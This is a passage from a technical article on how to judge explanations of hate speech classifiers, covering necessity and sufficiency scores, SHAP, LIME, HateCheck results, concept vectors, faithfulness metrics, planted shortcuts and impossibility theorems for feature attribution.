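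Suppose that the invented classifiers A and B use a threshold of 0.5 and that we delete words instead of replacing them. "Women" then has a necessity of 1 in both, because neither classifier labels "I hate" hateful. Its sufficiency is 0 in A and 1 in B, because only B labels "I women" hateful. Deleting only "hate" leaves "I women", so "hate" has a necessity of 1 in A and 0 in B. Its sufficiency is 0 in both. In A, each word is therefore necessary and neither is sufficient, which is the pattern these scores show when a classifier relies on a combination of words.

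Both scores count labels, so a change in probability doesn't affect them unless it crosses the threshold. If removing a word lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, the word has zero necessity in that test.

### Replacing words with neutral text

To estimate the necessity of "women", a program masks that word along with many different subsets of the post's other words. A language model fills the gaps, and the classifier labels each resulting version. The necessity score is the share of versions that the classifier no longer labels hateful. To estimate sufficiency, the program keeps "women" and masks subsets of the other words, and the score is the share of versions still labeled hateful.

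The necessity estimate weights each version in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of replaced words, because a flip after one replacement is better evidence about that word than a flip after five. The sufficiency estimate weights each version in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of original words kept. Balkır and colleagues generated about 100 versions per word for each score. Their 120 test sentences needed 66,120 versions, which took about six hours on a quad-core processor.

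The language model that fills the gaps is a version of GPT-2 trained on 130,430 posts that annotators had labelled harmless. If it had also been trained on hateful posts, it might write an insult around the word "Muslims" whenever that word stayed in place. Even a perfect classifier would then label the new text hateful, and "Muslims" would appear sufficient for that label although the insult caused it. When the gaps are filled with neutral text, a hateful label is much more likely to come from the words that stayed.

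BERT could also fill the gaps, but it predicts a masked word correctly about half the time. When it puts the same word back, the classifier's score does not change, so predictable words would seem unimportant even if the classifier relied on them.

Readers can check a score by reading the refills. Some refills replace only the target, as in "I hate surprises". But from a template calling a group the dumbest people, the language model produced "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people", which changes the target and adds a negation. If the classifier's label then changes, the negation could have caused it rather than the target, so refills like this can make necessity too high.

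Balkır and colleagues also repeated the experiment with BERT's mask token in place of the refills. In one classifier, the necessity of "women" fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Sufficiency changed by no more than 0.01 in any classifier. Masking is faster and preserved the overall pattern, but necessity scores from the two versions are not interchangeable.

### What the two scores revealed about six classifiers

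The test sentences came from *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English texts that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote to find out which kinds of post a classifier gets wrong. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, and chose 29 tests from 59 candidates. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful texts, such as threats and slurs. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which contrasts with "I hate immigrants".

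Most of the texts come from templates, with seven groups inserted in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Differences in accuracy between the groups therefore come from the identity term. Five annotators checked each text, and Röttger and colleagues discarded every template that had produced an ambiguous one. They warn that passing a test only shows that a classifier lacks one particular weakness.

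Balkır and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on each of three datasets, one to detect hate speech and one to detect abuse in general. The datasets, Founta, Davidson and Vidgen, are named after their first authors. The researchers then calculated the necessity and sufficiency of the identity term in openly hateful HateCheck sentences about women and Muslims, using only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

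In the classifier Founta2018-hate, "women" had an average sufficiency of 0.29 and "Muslims" had 0.81. HateCheck has 45 neutral or positive statements about each group, such as "I live with two Muslims". The classifier wrongly flagged one of the statements about women (2%) and 35 of those about Muslims (78%). The sufficiency scores came only from hateful sentences, yet the group with the higher score was also the one whose harmless mentions the classifier flagged more often.

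The table compares sufficiency with the false positive rate (FP) on these statements and with the average score from SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values.

| Classifier | "women": sufficiency | FP | SHAP | "Muslims": sufficiency | FP | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
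| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The first three rows have identical false positive rates. That could be a coincidence, but a copying error in the published table seems at least as likely. Even without those rows, higher sufficiency mostly goes with more false positives. But a sufficiency score doesn't translate into a particular error rate, and the evidence covers only two identity terms.

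SHAP scores often follow the same pattern, but a single score cannot distinguish a word that is highly sufficient from one that is mainly necessary. In one case, "Muslims" scores 0.39 in the Founta abuse classifier and 0.37 in the Davidson abuse classifier, although their false positive rates are 0.78 and 0.22. The word's sufficiency is 0.82 in the Founta classifier. In the Davidson classifier, its necessity is 0.83 and its sufficiency is 0.41.

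LIME did worse. It gave "Muslims" an average score of −0.002 in the Davidson hate classifier, which flagged most harmless mentions of Muslims if the published rate is right. "Women" scored almost the same in the Founta abuse classifier (0.011) and the Vidgen hate classifier (0.012), although their false positive rates for women were 0.02 and 0.36. All of LIME's averages were between −0.04 and 0.09. Balkır and colleagues used LIME's default settings, which may partly explain these results.

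Low necessity goes with a different mistake, ignoring who the target is. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both identity terms, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims". It flagged 72% of insults to individuals, 45% of insults to groups such as artists and capitalists, and 37% of complaints about objects such as cauliflower. An abuse classifier can reasonably flag insults to individuals, but not complaints about objects. The Vidgen hate classifier, whose necessities for the two terms were 0.96 and 0.97, flagged 2% of the insults to these groups and none of the insults to individuals or complaints about objects.

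A word's role can depend heavily on the words around it. In "These women disgust me so much", "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 for the classifier Founta2018-hate. When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.20, while "Muslims" had a necessity and a sufficiency of 1. The hate speech label depended on "disgust" in the sentence about women, but "Muslims" was enough by itself to produce that label.

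### Meaning that no single word carries

Even with two scores per word, an explanation describes words one at a time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that when a classifier wrongly labeled harmless comments toxic, SHAP sometimes highlighted single swear words or bits of political jargon. The paper presents this as a weakness of SHAP, but the highlights may have been faithful if the classifier reacted to those words and ignored the context. The highlights couldn't show the context that should have changed the decision.

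Negation is the simplest case. If a classifier handles "No Muslim deserves to die" correctly, "no" would get a strongly negative score, because removing it turns the sentence into a call for death. In a sentence saying that Muslim lives do not matter, "not" would get a strongly positive score. Both scores would be right, but neither would show that the word reverses the meaning of other words.

Three of the four classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested mislabelled most of the harmless negated sentences. Two BERT classifiers labelled only 12.8% and 12.0% of them correctly, and Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw, only 3.8%. SiftNinja, another commercial service, got 96.2% right, but it also labelled 91% of HateCheck's hateful texts harmless. All four classifiers got at least 98% of harmless swearing right, so general confusion about strong language does not explain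 the failures.

Quotation poses a similar problem. People who oppose hate speech often repeat it, as in "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". Philosophers distinguish between using words, as the original post does, and mentioning them, as counter-speech does. In this example, "the charge that" marks the mention, but a word-level explanation would probably highlight "Jews" and "greedy" in both texts.

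Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using pairs of hateful statements and replies written by experts. Perspective flagged 21% of the replies based on its identity attack score, a RoBERTa classifier flagged 18%, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. These models are old now, but one result helps to explain the mistakes. The researchers also asked the GPT models whether each reply used the problematic words or only mentioned them. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies where it answered this question wrongly and 4.5% of those where it answered correctly.

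Perspective did much worse on HateCheck, where it wrongly flagged more than 80% of the counter-speech. HateCheck's examples are short and often repeat a complete hateful statement. The experts' replies were usually less direct. The longest run of words shared by a reply and the original averaged only 3.4 words across all the pairs in the study, including those about misinformation. Perspective may also have changed between the two tests. Either way, a classifier's error rate on counter-speech depends heavily on how much of the original text the reply repeats.

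Whether a reclaimed slur is friendly can depend on who is speaking and to whom. The post may not contain that information, in which case no method of scoring its words could recover it. HateCheck avoids the hardest cases by using sentences that are clearly harmless, such as those in which a speaker proudly applies the slur to himself. The two BERT classifiers still labelled only 39.5% and 33.3% of these sentences correctly.

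The classifiers' mistakes on reclaimed slurs depended on which slur was used. The BERT classifier trained on the Davidson data got every reclaimed "b\*tch" right and every reclaimed "f\*g" wrong, so it seems much more likely to have learned a separate rule for each slur than to have learned to recognize reclamation. These rules also don't transfer easily to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

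Implicit hate is hateful text that contains no slur or openly abusive word. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) gives the example of a statement that there is a direct correlation between people's worth and the amount of melanin in their skin. The words "correlation", "worth" and "melanin" are harmless, and the statement doesn't name a group. Deleting any of these words may destroy the racist claim, so in a good classifier several of them would be necessary for the hate label and none would be sufficient.

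Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft and two from Google, including Perspective. All five missed too much implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black". This is consistent with both kinds of error, because a harmless post can contain such a term and a hateful post can lack one.

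The method of Balkır and colleagues gives scores only for posts that the classifier labels hateful, so it gives none when the classifier misses implicit hate. They argue that it makes little sense to ask why an ordinary sentence is not hate speech. This is reasonable for "I would like some coffee", but a person who reports the melanin post has good reason to ask why the classifier did not label it hateful.

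Recognising some hateful posts requires knowledge of the world and reasoning across sentences. Kennedy and colleagues quote a post saying that Donald Trump was criticised for insulting Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, and then that he was "simply speaking the truth". The second sentence turns a report of an insult into an endorsement of it. An explanation that highlighted "truth" would be baffling unless it also showed what the word referred to.

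### Scores for phrases and combinations

One remedy is to score phrases as well as words. Jin and colleagues arrange the scores in a hierarchy, with single words at the bottom and longer phrases above them. A reader can then see that "interesting" is positive, that "not interesting" is negative, and that combining the two words produces the change.

The effect of a combination is the difference between the score of the phrase and the scores of its parts:

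interaction = score("hate women") − score("hate") − score("women")

To calculate the interaction between two words, we need a score for each that excludes the other's influence, such as the effect of adding that word alone to "I". Subtracting these scores from the words' combined effect gives an interaction of 0.60 in classifier A and −0.05 in classifier B. Occlusion counts the 0.60 in classifier A towards both words, so using its scores would give 0.85 − 0.75 − 0.70 = −0.60, wrongly suggesting that the words weaken each other. This is why Jin and colleagues insist on measuring a phrase's importance independently of its context.

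Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank explanations of a BERT film-review classifier by how much each would make them trust its predictions. Hierarchies made with sampling and occlusion ranked significantly higher than those from two other methods. People found these hierarchies more convincing, but the hierarchies may not accurately reflect how the classifier works. The experiments also did not include hate speech.

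A hierarchy built from neighbouring words can miss combinations of words that are far apart, such as a group named in one sentence and an insult in the next. Checking every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since a 20-word post has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *SPEX* (2025) introduces a method for finding important interactions in long inputs. In tests that masked the highest-ranked parts of long inputs and measured how much the output changed, it did better than methods that score each part separately. Most social media posts are short, however, and on shorter sentiment tasks similar to movie reviews it was only competitive with other interaction methods.

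### Scores for concepts

People can express disgust or praise in hundreds of ways, and separate scores for "vile", "repulsive" and "disgusting" don't show whether a classifier has learned the general idea. A concept activation vector represents such an idea as a direction among the numbers inside the classifier. Researchers first used these vectors on image classifiers, for example to check whether stripes count towards the label "zebra". Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, adapted the method to RoBERTa classifiers of abusive text:

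1. Collect about 100 texts that express the concept.
2. Run them through the classifier and record the internal representation on which it bases each decision.
3. Average the representations of five randomly chosen examples to get a concept vector v.
4. For each of 2,000 ordinary tweets, calculate whether a tiny step in the direction of v would raise the logit for "abusive".
5. Take the share of tweets for which it would. This is the concept's score.
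6. Repeat with other random sets of five, and compare the scores with those for a "concept" made of random tweets.

The fourth step calculates the slope S(x) = ∇h(r) · v, where r is the representation of tweet x and h converts r into the logit. A concept score of 1 means the slope is positive for every tweet.

Two general classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic and the anti-Asian abuse that came with it had concept scores of 0.96 and 0.92 for explicit abuse of this kind. For implicit abuse from a dataset on prejudice against East Asians, both scored 0.00. One classifier accordingly missed a tweet that called the virus a biological attack by China. A classifier trained on that dataset scored 0.90 for explicit abuse and 0.87 for implicit abuse.

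The researchers then used the method to choose new training data. They mixed each candidate tweet into the examples of explicit abuse and measured how far the concept score fell, assuming that a larger fall meant a less explicit tweet. Adding the 3,000 tweets with the lowest scores raised one classifier's AUC on the East Asian data from 0.64 to 0.81, while adding the entire training set of 16,000 tweets raised it only to 0.72. This gain is better evidence for the method than the concept scores alone, because it shows that the scores can be used to find tweets that improve the classifier.

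Concept vectors can also show how an identity term interacts with the tone of a sentence. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined a toxicity classifier whose developers had already tried to reduce its bias. For sentences of the form "They are" plus an adjective, the concept score for toxicity was 0.87 with very negative adjectives and 0 with neutral and positive ones. When the sentences named gay people, Black people or Muslims, the scores stayed high even with positive adjectives. Adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation would therefore tend to make the classifier rate the conversation as more toxic. By contrast, when the sentences named disabled people, the classifier did not respond even to very negative adjectives.

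The direction of an effect doesn't show its size, so *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) adds a measure of magnitude, the sum of the positive slopes divided by the number of texts. It applies both measures to the concept of describing a protected group with words of disgust or anger. Such descriptions are often hateful, but they also occur in counter-speech such as "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting".

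Two of their three classifiers, Jigsaw and TweetEval, had the highest possible direction score, 1. Their magnitudes were 0.04 and 0.15 respectively, and only TweetEval's was significantly above the value for random tweets. On HateCheck, TweetEval was the worst at separating hateful descriptions from counter-speech. Its accuracy, averaged over all thresholds, was 50%, no better than guessing, while Jigsaw's was 60%. The third classifier, Civil Comments, reached 59%, although its direction score was not significantly different from chance. The magnitude measure identified the worst classifier here, but three classifiers are too few to show how reliably it would do so elsewhere.

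The score also depends on how the vector is computed. The original method trains a linear classifier to separate the concept's examples from random texts. The 2022 work on anti-Asian abuse found that the results varied too much with the choice of random texts to be reproducible, so it averaged the examples instead. The 2023 work went back to the linear classifier. Its random "concepts" had direction scores averaging 0.7 for Jigsaw and TweetEval, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so even a score of 1 is less than one standard deviation above the random average.

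A concept score of zero is also hard to interpret. The concept may have been absent from the training data, the classifier may have learned that it is irrelevant, or the examples may have too little in common to define a direction. Like gradient methods, concept vectors require access to the classifier's internals, so outsiders cannot use them to test commercial moderation services.

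## Testing whether the highlighted words are what the classifier used

Anyone who can run a classifier can test a highlight. They can remove the highlighted words and see whether the probability falls, or keep only those words and see whether it holds. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these tests into two metrics:

comprehensiveness = f(post) − f(post without the highlighted words)

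sufficiency = f(post) − f(highlighted words only)

Here f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it gave the full post. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The scale of the sufficiency metric is therefore the reverse of that for word sufficiency, where a high value means that the word is enough on its own to keep the label.

### Scoring a highlight

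The table applies both metrics to "I hate women" in the invented classifiers A and B. As before, "I" always stays.

| Highlighted | A: comprehensiveness | A: sufficiency | B: comprehensiveness | B: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "women" | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| "hate" | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| both words | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

Highlighting "women" in B gives a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Both scores are good, and correctly so, because B does rely on "women". But the presence of that word is a bad reason to label a post hateful, so a moderator should not take good scores on these metrics as support for the decision.

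For classifier A, neither word alone does well on both metrics, because A depends on the combination. Highlighting both words gives the best result for either classifier, and highlighting a whole post would always give a sufficiency of zero, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of highlighted words. DeYoung and colleagues either use the average number of words that people highlighted in the same dataset or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The second method suits long documents better than tweets, since 1% of a 20-word post is less than one word.

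The values also need to be compared with those for random words. On film reviews, LIME's top words had an average comprehensiveness of only 0.187, but random words got 0.058. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the figures were 0.437 and 0.081. Hate speech researchers still use both metrics. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports comprehensiveness between 0.26 and 0.48 for BERT classifiers on HateXplain. With large language models, the amount of computation becomes a problem, so *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) tests only 200 texts per dataset.

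Some methods have a built-in advantage in these tests. The occlusion score of "women" in B is 0.70, the same as the comprehensiveness of highlighting that word, because the two calculations are the same. Occlusion therefore always finds the one-word highlight with the highest comprehensiveness. Another common check is whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Sarpong and Commey point out that this check is trivial for any method that guarantees the result, such as Integrated Gradients. Nguyen found that this check and removal tests can disagree.

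A method can also skip word scores and search directly for the highlight that gives the best result. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) let each method run a BERT classifier about 1,000 times per text. Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 percentage points. A more systematic search did even better.

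Newer versions of the metrics partly blur every word according to its score, so they don't need a cut-off. However, they may destroy more or less of the text when a method spreads its scores widely than when it concentrates them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information.

### Texts unlike anything in the training data

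The main flaw of removal tests, which KernelSHAP shares, is that they run the classifier on broken texts. A classifier trained on whole posts has had few training examples like "I women", so its output may change because the text is odd rather than because an important word is missing. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.40 to any text with several gaps. For a post that originally got 0.90, any highlight of several words, even a random one, would then have a comprehensiveness of 0.50.

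Comparing the effect of removing the highlighted words with the effect of removing an equal number of random words would expose this case. This is only a partial solution, because removing some words disrupts a sentence more than removing others.

Sara Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that we can't tell whether the drop after words are removed comes from the missing information or from the strange input that remains. Hase and colleagues think a stronger argument is needed, because with a single trained classifier, removing the words is undoubtedly what changed the output. They object instead that the size of the change depends on things people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

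In one example, a developer trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves a mask token, which never appeared in that training. BERT's output for the token therefore depends largely on its earlier training and on the random numbers used to initialise it. Each word's score is the difference between BERT's output for the word and this arbitrary output, although a reader would assume that the score reflects what BERT learned about the word.

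Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and found that the choice of method could noticeably change the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 points less accurate when zeros replaced the words' embeddings than when mask tokens replaced the words. RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate when the words were deleted than when they were excluded from its attention calculations. For classifiers without special training, the researchers recommend using mask tokens or excluding the words from attention.

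### Retraining, masked training and natural refills

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem, first for images, by retraining the classifier on the incomplete inputs. Madsen, Meade and colleagues adapted the method to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). They mask the 10% of tokens with the highest importance scores in every text, train a new classifier on the result, and repeat with larger shares. If the new classifiers do worse than ones trained on randomly masked texts, the scores are at least partly faithful.

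Redundant words complicate this test. If "great" is masked in "The movie is great. I really liked it", a retrained classifier can still learn from "liked" that the review is positive. The test could then reject an explanation that correctly identified "great" as the word the original classifier relied on. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculate the scores after each round, so that "liked" moves up the ranking and is masked next.

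Retraining takes a lot of computation because each method needs new classifiers at every step. The new classifiers also differ from the one whose decisions need explaining. And because the scores refer to a particular label, the position of the gaps can reveal that label. The study is still useful because it found that no method was consistently the most faithful across eight datasets and two kinds of network. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient and was rarely worth it.

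A solution that needs less computation is to train the classifier on incomplete texts from the start. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text that kept only between 5% and 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. The comprehensiveness of the best highlights found by random search also fell on every dataset in their main comparison, by up to 24 points. High comprehensiveness scores for ordinary classifiers therefore seem to come partly from their erratic outputs on incomplete texts.

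In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) train classifiers with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked in half of the training examples. They also test statistically whether the masked texts still resemble the training data. Across 16 datasets, explanation methods that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient methods for these classifiers. The results apply only to classifiers trained this way, and only the developer can train them, so someone auditing a commercial moderation service has to work with the classifier as it is.

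For someone who can see only the classifier's labels, the best option is to replace the removed words with natural refills, as Balkır and colleagues do. However, the refills come from a second model, which influences the result. Refills did badly in the comparison by Hase and colleagues, where averaging over words proposed by BERT often gave accuracy more than ten points below the best method. They interpret this as a sign that the refilled texts were further from the training data. Another possibility is that some refills changed the meaning of the text.

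### Planting a shortcut

Removal tests have no known correct answer to check against, because nobody knows which words the classifier used. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created known answers by planting shortcuts in the training data. They used two datasets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labeled for toxicity, in which 9% of the comments were toxic.

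The researchers copied some of the texts, inserted invented tokens, and relabeled the copies according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token meant "toxic" and another meant "not toxic", whatever the comment said. In a harder version, these tokens counted only if a third token was also present. In the last version, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

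The researchers then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On new texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, every classifier trained with a shortcut got at least 99.7% right, while those trained on the original data got 50%. Average accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by no more than 0.6 points, so a developer looking only at those results could easily have missed the shortcuts.

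A good scoring method should rank the planted tokens first. For the toxicity data, the table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first when a single token was planted, or in the top two when a pair was planted. The recurrent network is an LSTM, a common type of model from before BERT. The Integrated Gradients results are for explanations of the model's logits.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | Recurrent: single token | Recurrent: token in context | Recurrent: ordered pair |
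|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Input times gradient | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 100 copies | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

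The L2 norm of the gradient identified planted tokens almost perfectly for BERT but poorly for the recurrent network, while Integrated Gradients showed the opposite pattern. Using mask tokens as the baseline raised Integrated Gradients' score for single tokens in BERT to 0.69, but explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered it to 0.28. With the averaged gradient on BERT, a reader would have had to go down to 48th place in the ranking, on average, to find the single planted token.

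LIME reliably found single tokens when it had enough altered copies of the text, but it often missed part of a combination of tokens. Finding a single slur or identity term is therefore weak evidence that a method would also find a shortcut made of two words.

These results cast doubt on some earlier findings. According to Bastings and colleagues, the 2021 work that found "@", "!" and "is" among the influential features in the Davidson data used mean versions of the gradient and Integrated Gradients. In a test with single-word shortcuts planted in film reviews, these methods found the shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time. The punctuation may well have mattered to that classifier, but this is worth checking with a better method.

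The planted shortcuts are easier to detect than most real ones, because the invented token has no other meaning and completely determines the label. A word like "Muslims" may only raise the probability of "hateful", and its effect can change with the rest of the post. The published figures also come from a single training run of each classifier.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues tested every method on texts that contained the shortcut. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut may never look at such a text. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class.

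Gradient methods could find the tag when given images that contained it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between their highlights and the correct answer was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But they also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. The methods did not reliably reveal the blur, even when it was present.

For images without the tag, the explanations of the affected and normal networks differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four gradient methods. But a user would have to know which differences indicated a problem, and two separately trained networks may differ for harmless reasons. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It argues that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task.

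Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. When the researchers warned people about possible shortcuts, only those who saw concept-based explanations rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2.

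These experiments did not involve text, and a highlighted word is easier to recognise than a highlighted patch of an X-ray. But a hate speech classifier could also use features that aren't visible in any single word, such as a post's length or lack of capital letters, which would be more like the blur.

### The dispute over attention

In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the view that attention weights explain a network's predictions, even though the network itself uses those weights. They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer and found little correlation between the attention weights and the scores from gradients or occlusion. They also found very different attention weights that gave the same predictions. If two incompatible sets of weights produce the same output, they argued, neither can be the explanation for it. Madsen, Meade and colleagues summarise the paper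 and the replies to it.

The lack of correlation proves little, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged, because gradients and occlusion may themselves be unfaithful. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected to the argument from alternative attention weights because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly, and the network might never produce such weights from real text. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to have different attention weights but make the same predictions, they could not change the weights much without hurting performance. In a similar experiment in 2020, Danish Pruthi and colleagues changed the weights a lot without hurting performance.

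Madsen and colleagues argue that neither training experiment measures the faithfulness of attention in an ordinary network, because the networks in both were trained for a different purpose. In their own retraining test, the faithfulness of attention varied with the dataset, as it did for the other methods. Attention also concentrated its scores on fewer words, which makes its explanations easier to read.

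Attention did less well in the removal tests by DeYoung and colleagues. On a fact-checking dataset, its top words had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, hardly more than the 0.034 for random words, while LIME reached 0.212. Attention often matched people's highlights better than LIME did, so it can look more convincing while being less faithful. They suggest this is because the network mixes information between words before the attention layer assigns weights, so the numbers at the position of "women" already contain information from the neighbouring words.

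It seems that attention can be informative in a particular network but needs the same testing as any other score. An alternative is to use two models, one that selects words and another that classifies the post from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues consider such highlights faithful by construction, because the second model receives no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg have criticised this kind of design because the first model could in effect choose the label itself and then pass on whichever words lead the second model to the same label.

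### What word scores cannot settle

Methods can disagree completely about the importance of a single word. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient's L2 norm, the lowest from LIME and input times gradient, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. Some of the disagreement may arise because the norm ignores whether a word raises or lowers the classifier's score, but that less easily explains the middling score. A developer could not tell from these results whether the classifier associates certain names with good reviews.

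Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some questions cannot be answered reliably from the scores. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. In a linear method, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

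Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly, and has only the scores to go on. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the user recognises the behaviour they are looking for, across all models that have it. Specificity is the lowest probability that the user rules that behaviour out, across all models with the alternative behaviour. No rule for reading the scores can guarantee that the two add up to more than 1, which is what tossing a coin gives (0.5 + 0.5).

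The proof uses the fact that these scores depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. For example, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x = 1 a score of 0.993 for both the curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) and the straight line g(x) = 0.993x. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 adds only 0.003 to f, compared with 0.099 to g. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both.

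The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its current value, with part of the baseline outside that range, although the researchers say the proof extends to features with more than a few separate values. Second, the class of possible models must include certain functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks can represent. The theorem shows that a user needs to know more about the classifier than that it is a neural network, but it does not show that scores are wrong for every trained classifier.

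The theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values for words, because a word is either present or missing, while embeddings vary continuously. A third invented classifier shows that the same difficulty arises for words too.

| Words the classifier receives | Classifier A | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "I hate" | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| "I women" | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| "I hate women" | 0.90 | 0.90 |

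Classifiers A and C have the same Shapley values, 0.40 for "women" and 0.45 for "hate", so their explanations are identical. But removing "women" lowers the probability by 0.70 in A and has no effect in C. Unlike A, C would also flag a harmless mention of women.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training removes the problem. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. They then used explanation methods to judge whether a network's output rose or fell with a feature, and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

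The theorem leaves several possibilities open. In a linear model, such as a word-count model before its sum is converted to a probability, the scores show exactly what each feature does. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change. Scoring groups of features may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features separately fails even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for group scores.

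The most dependable test is to run the classifier on the relevant inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can show whether changing ten features by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%. That many runs would catch over 90% of sensitive models without false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. Questions about words often need far fewer runs. For example, one run on "I women" is enough to tell A from C.

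### A checking routine

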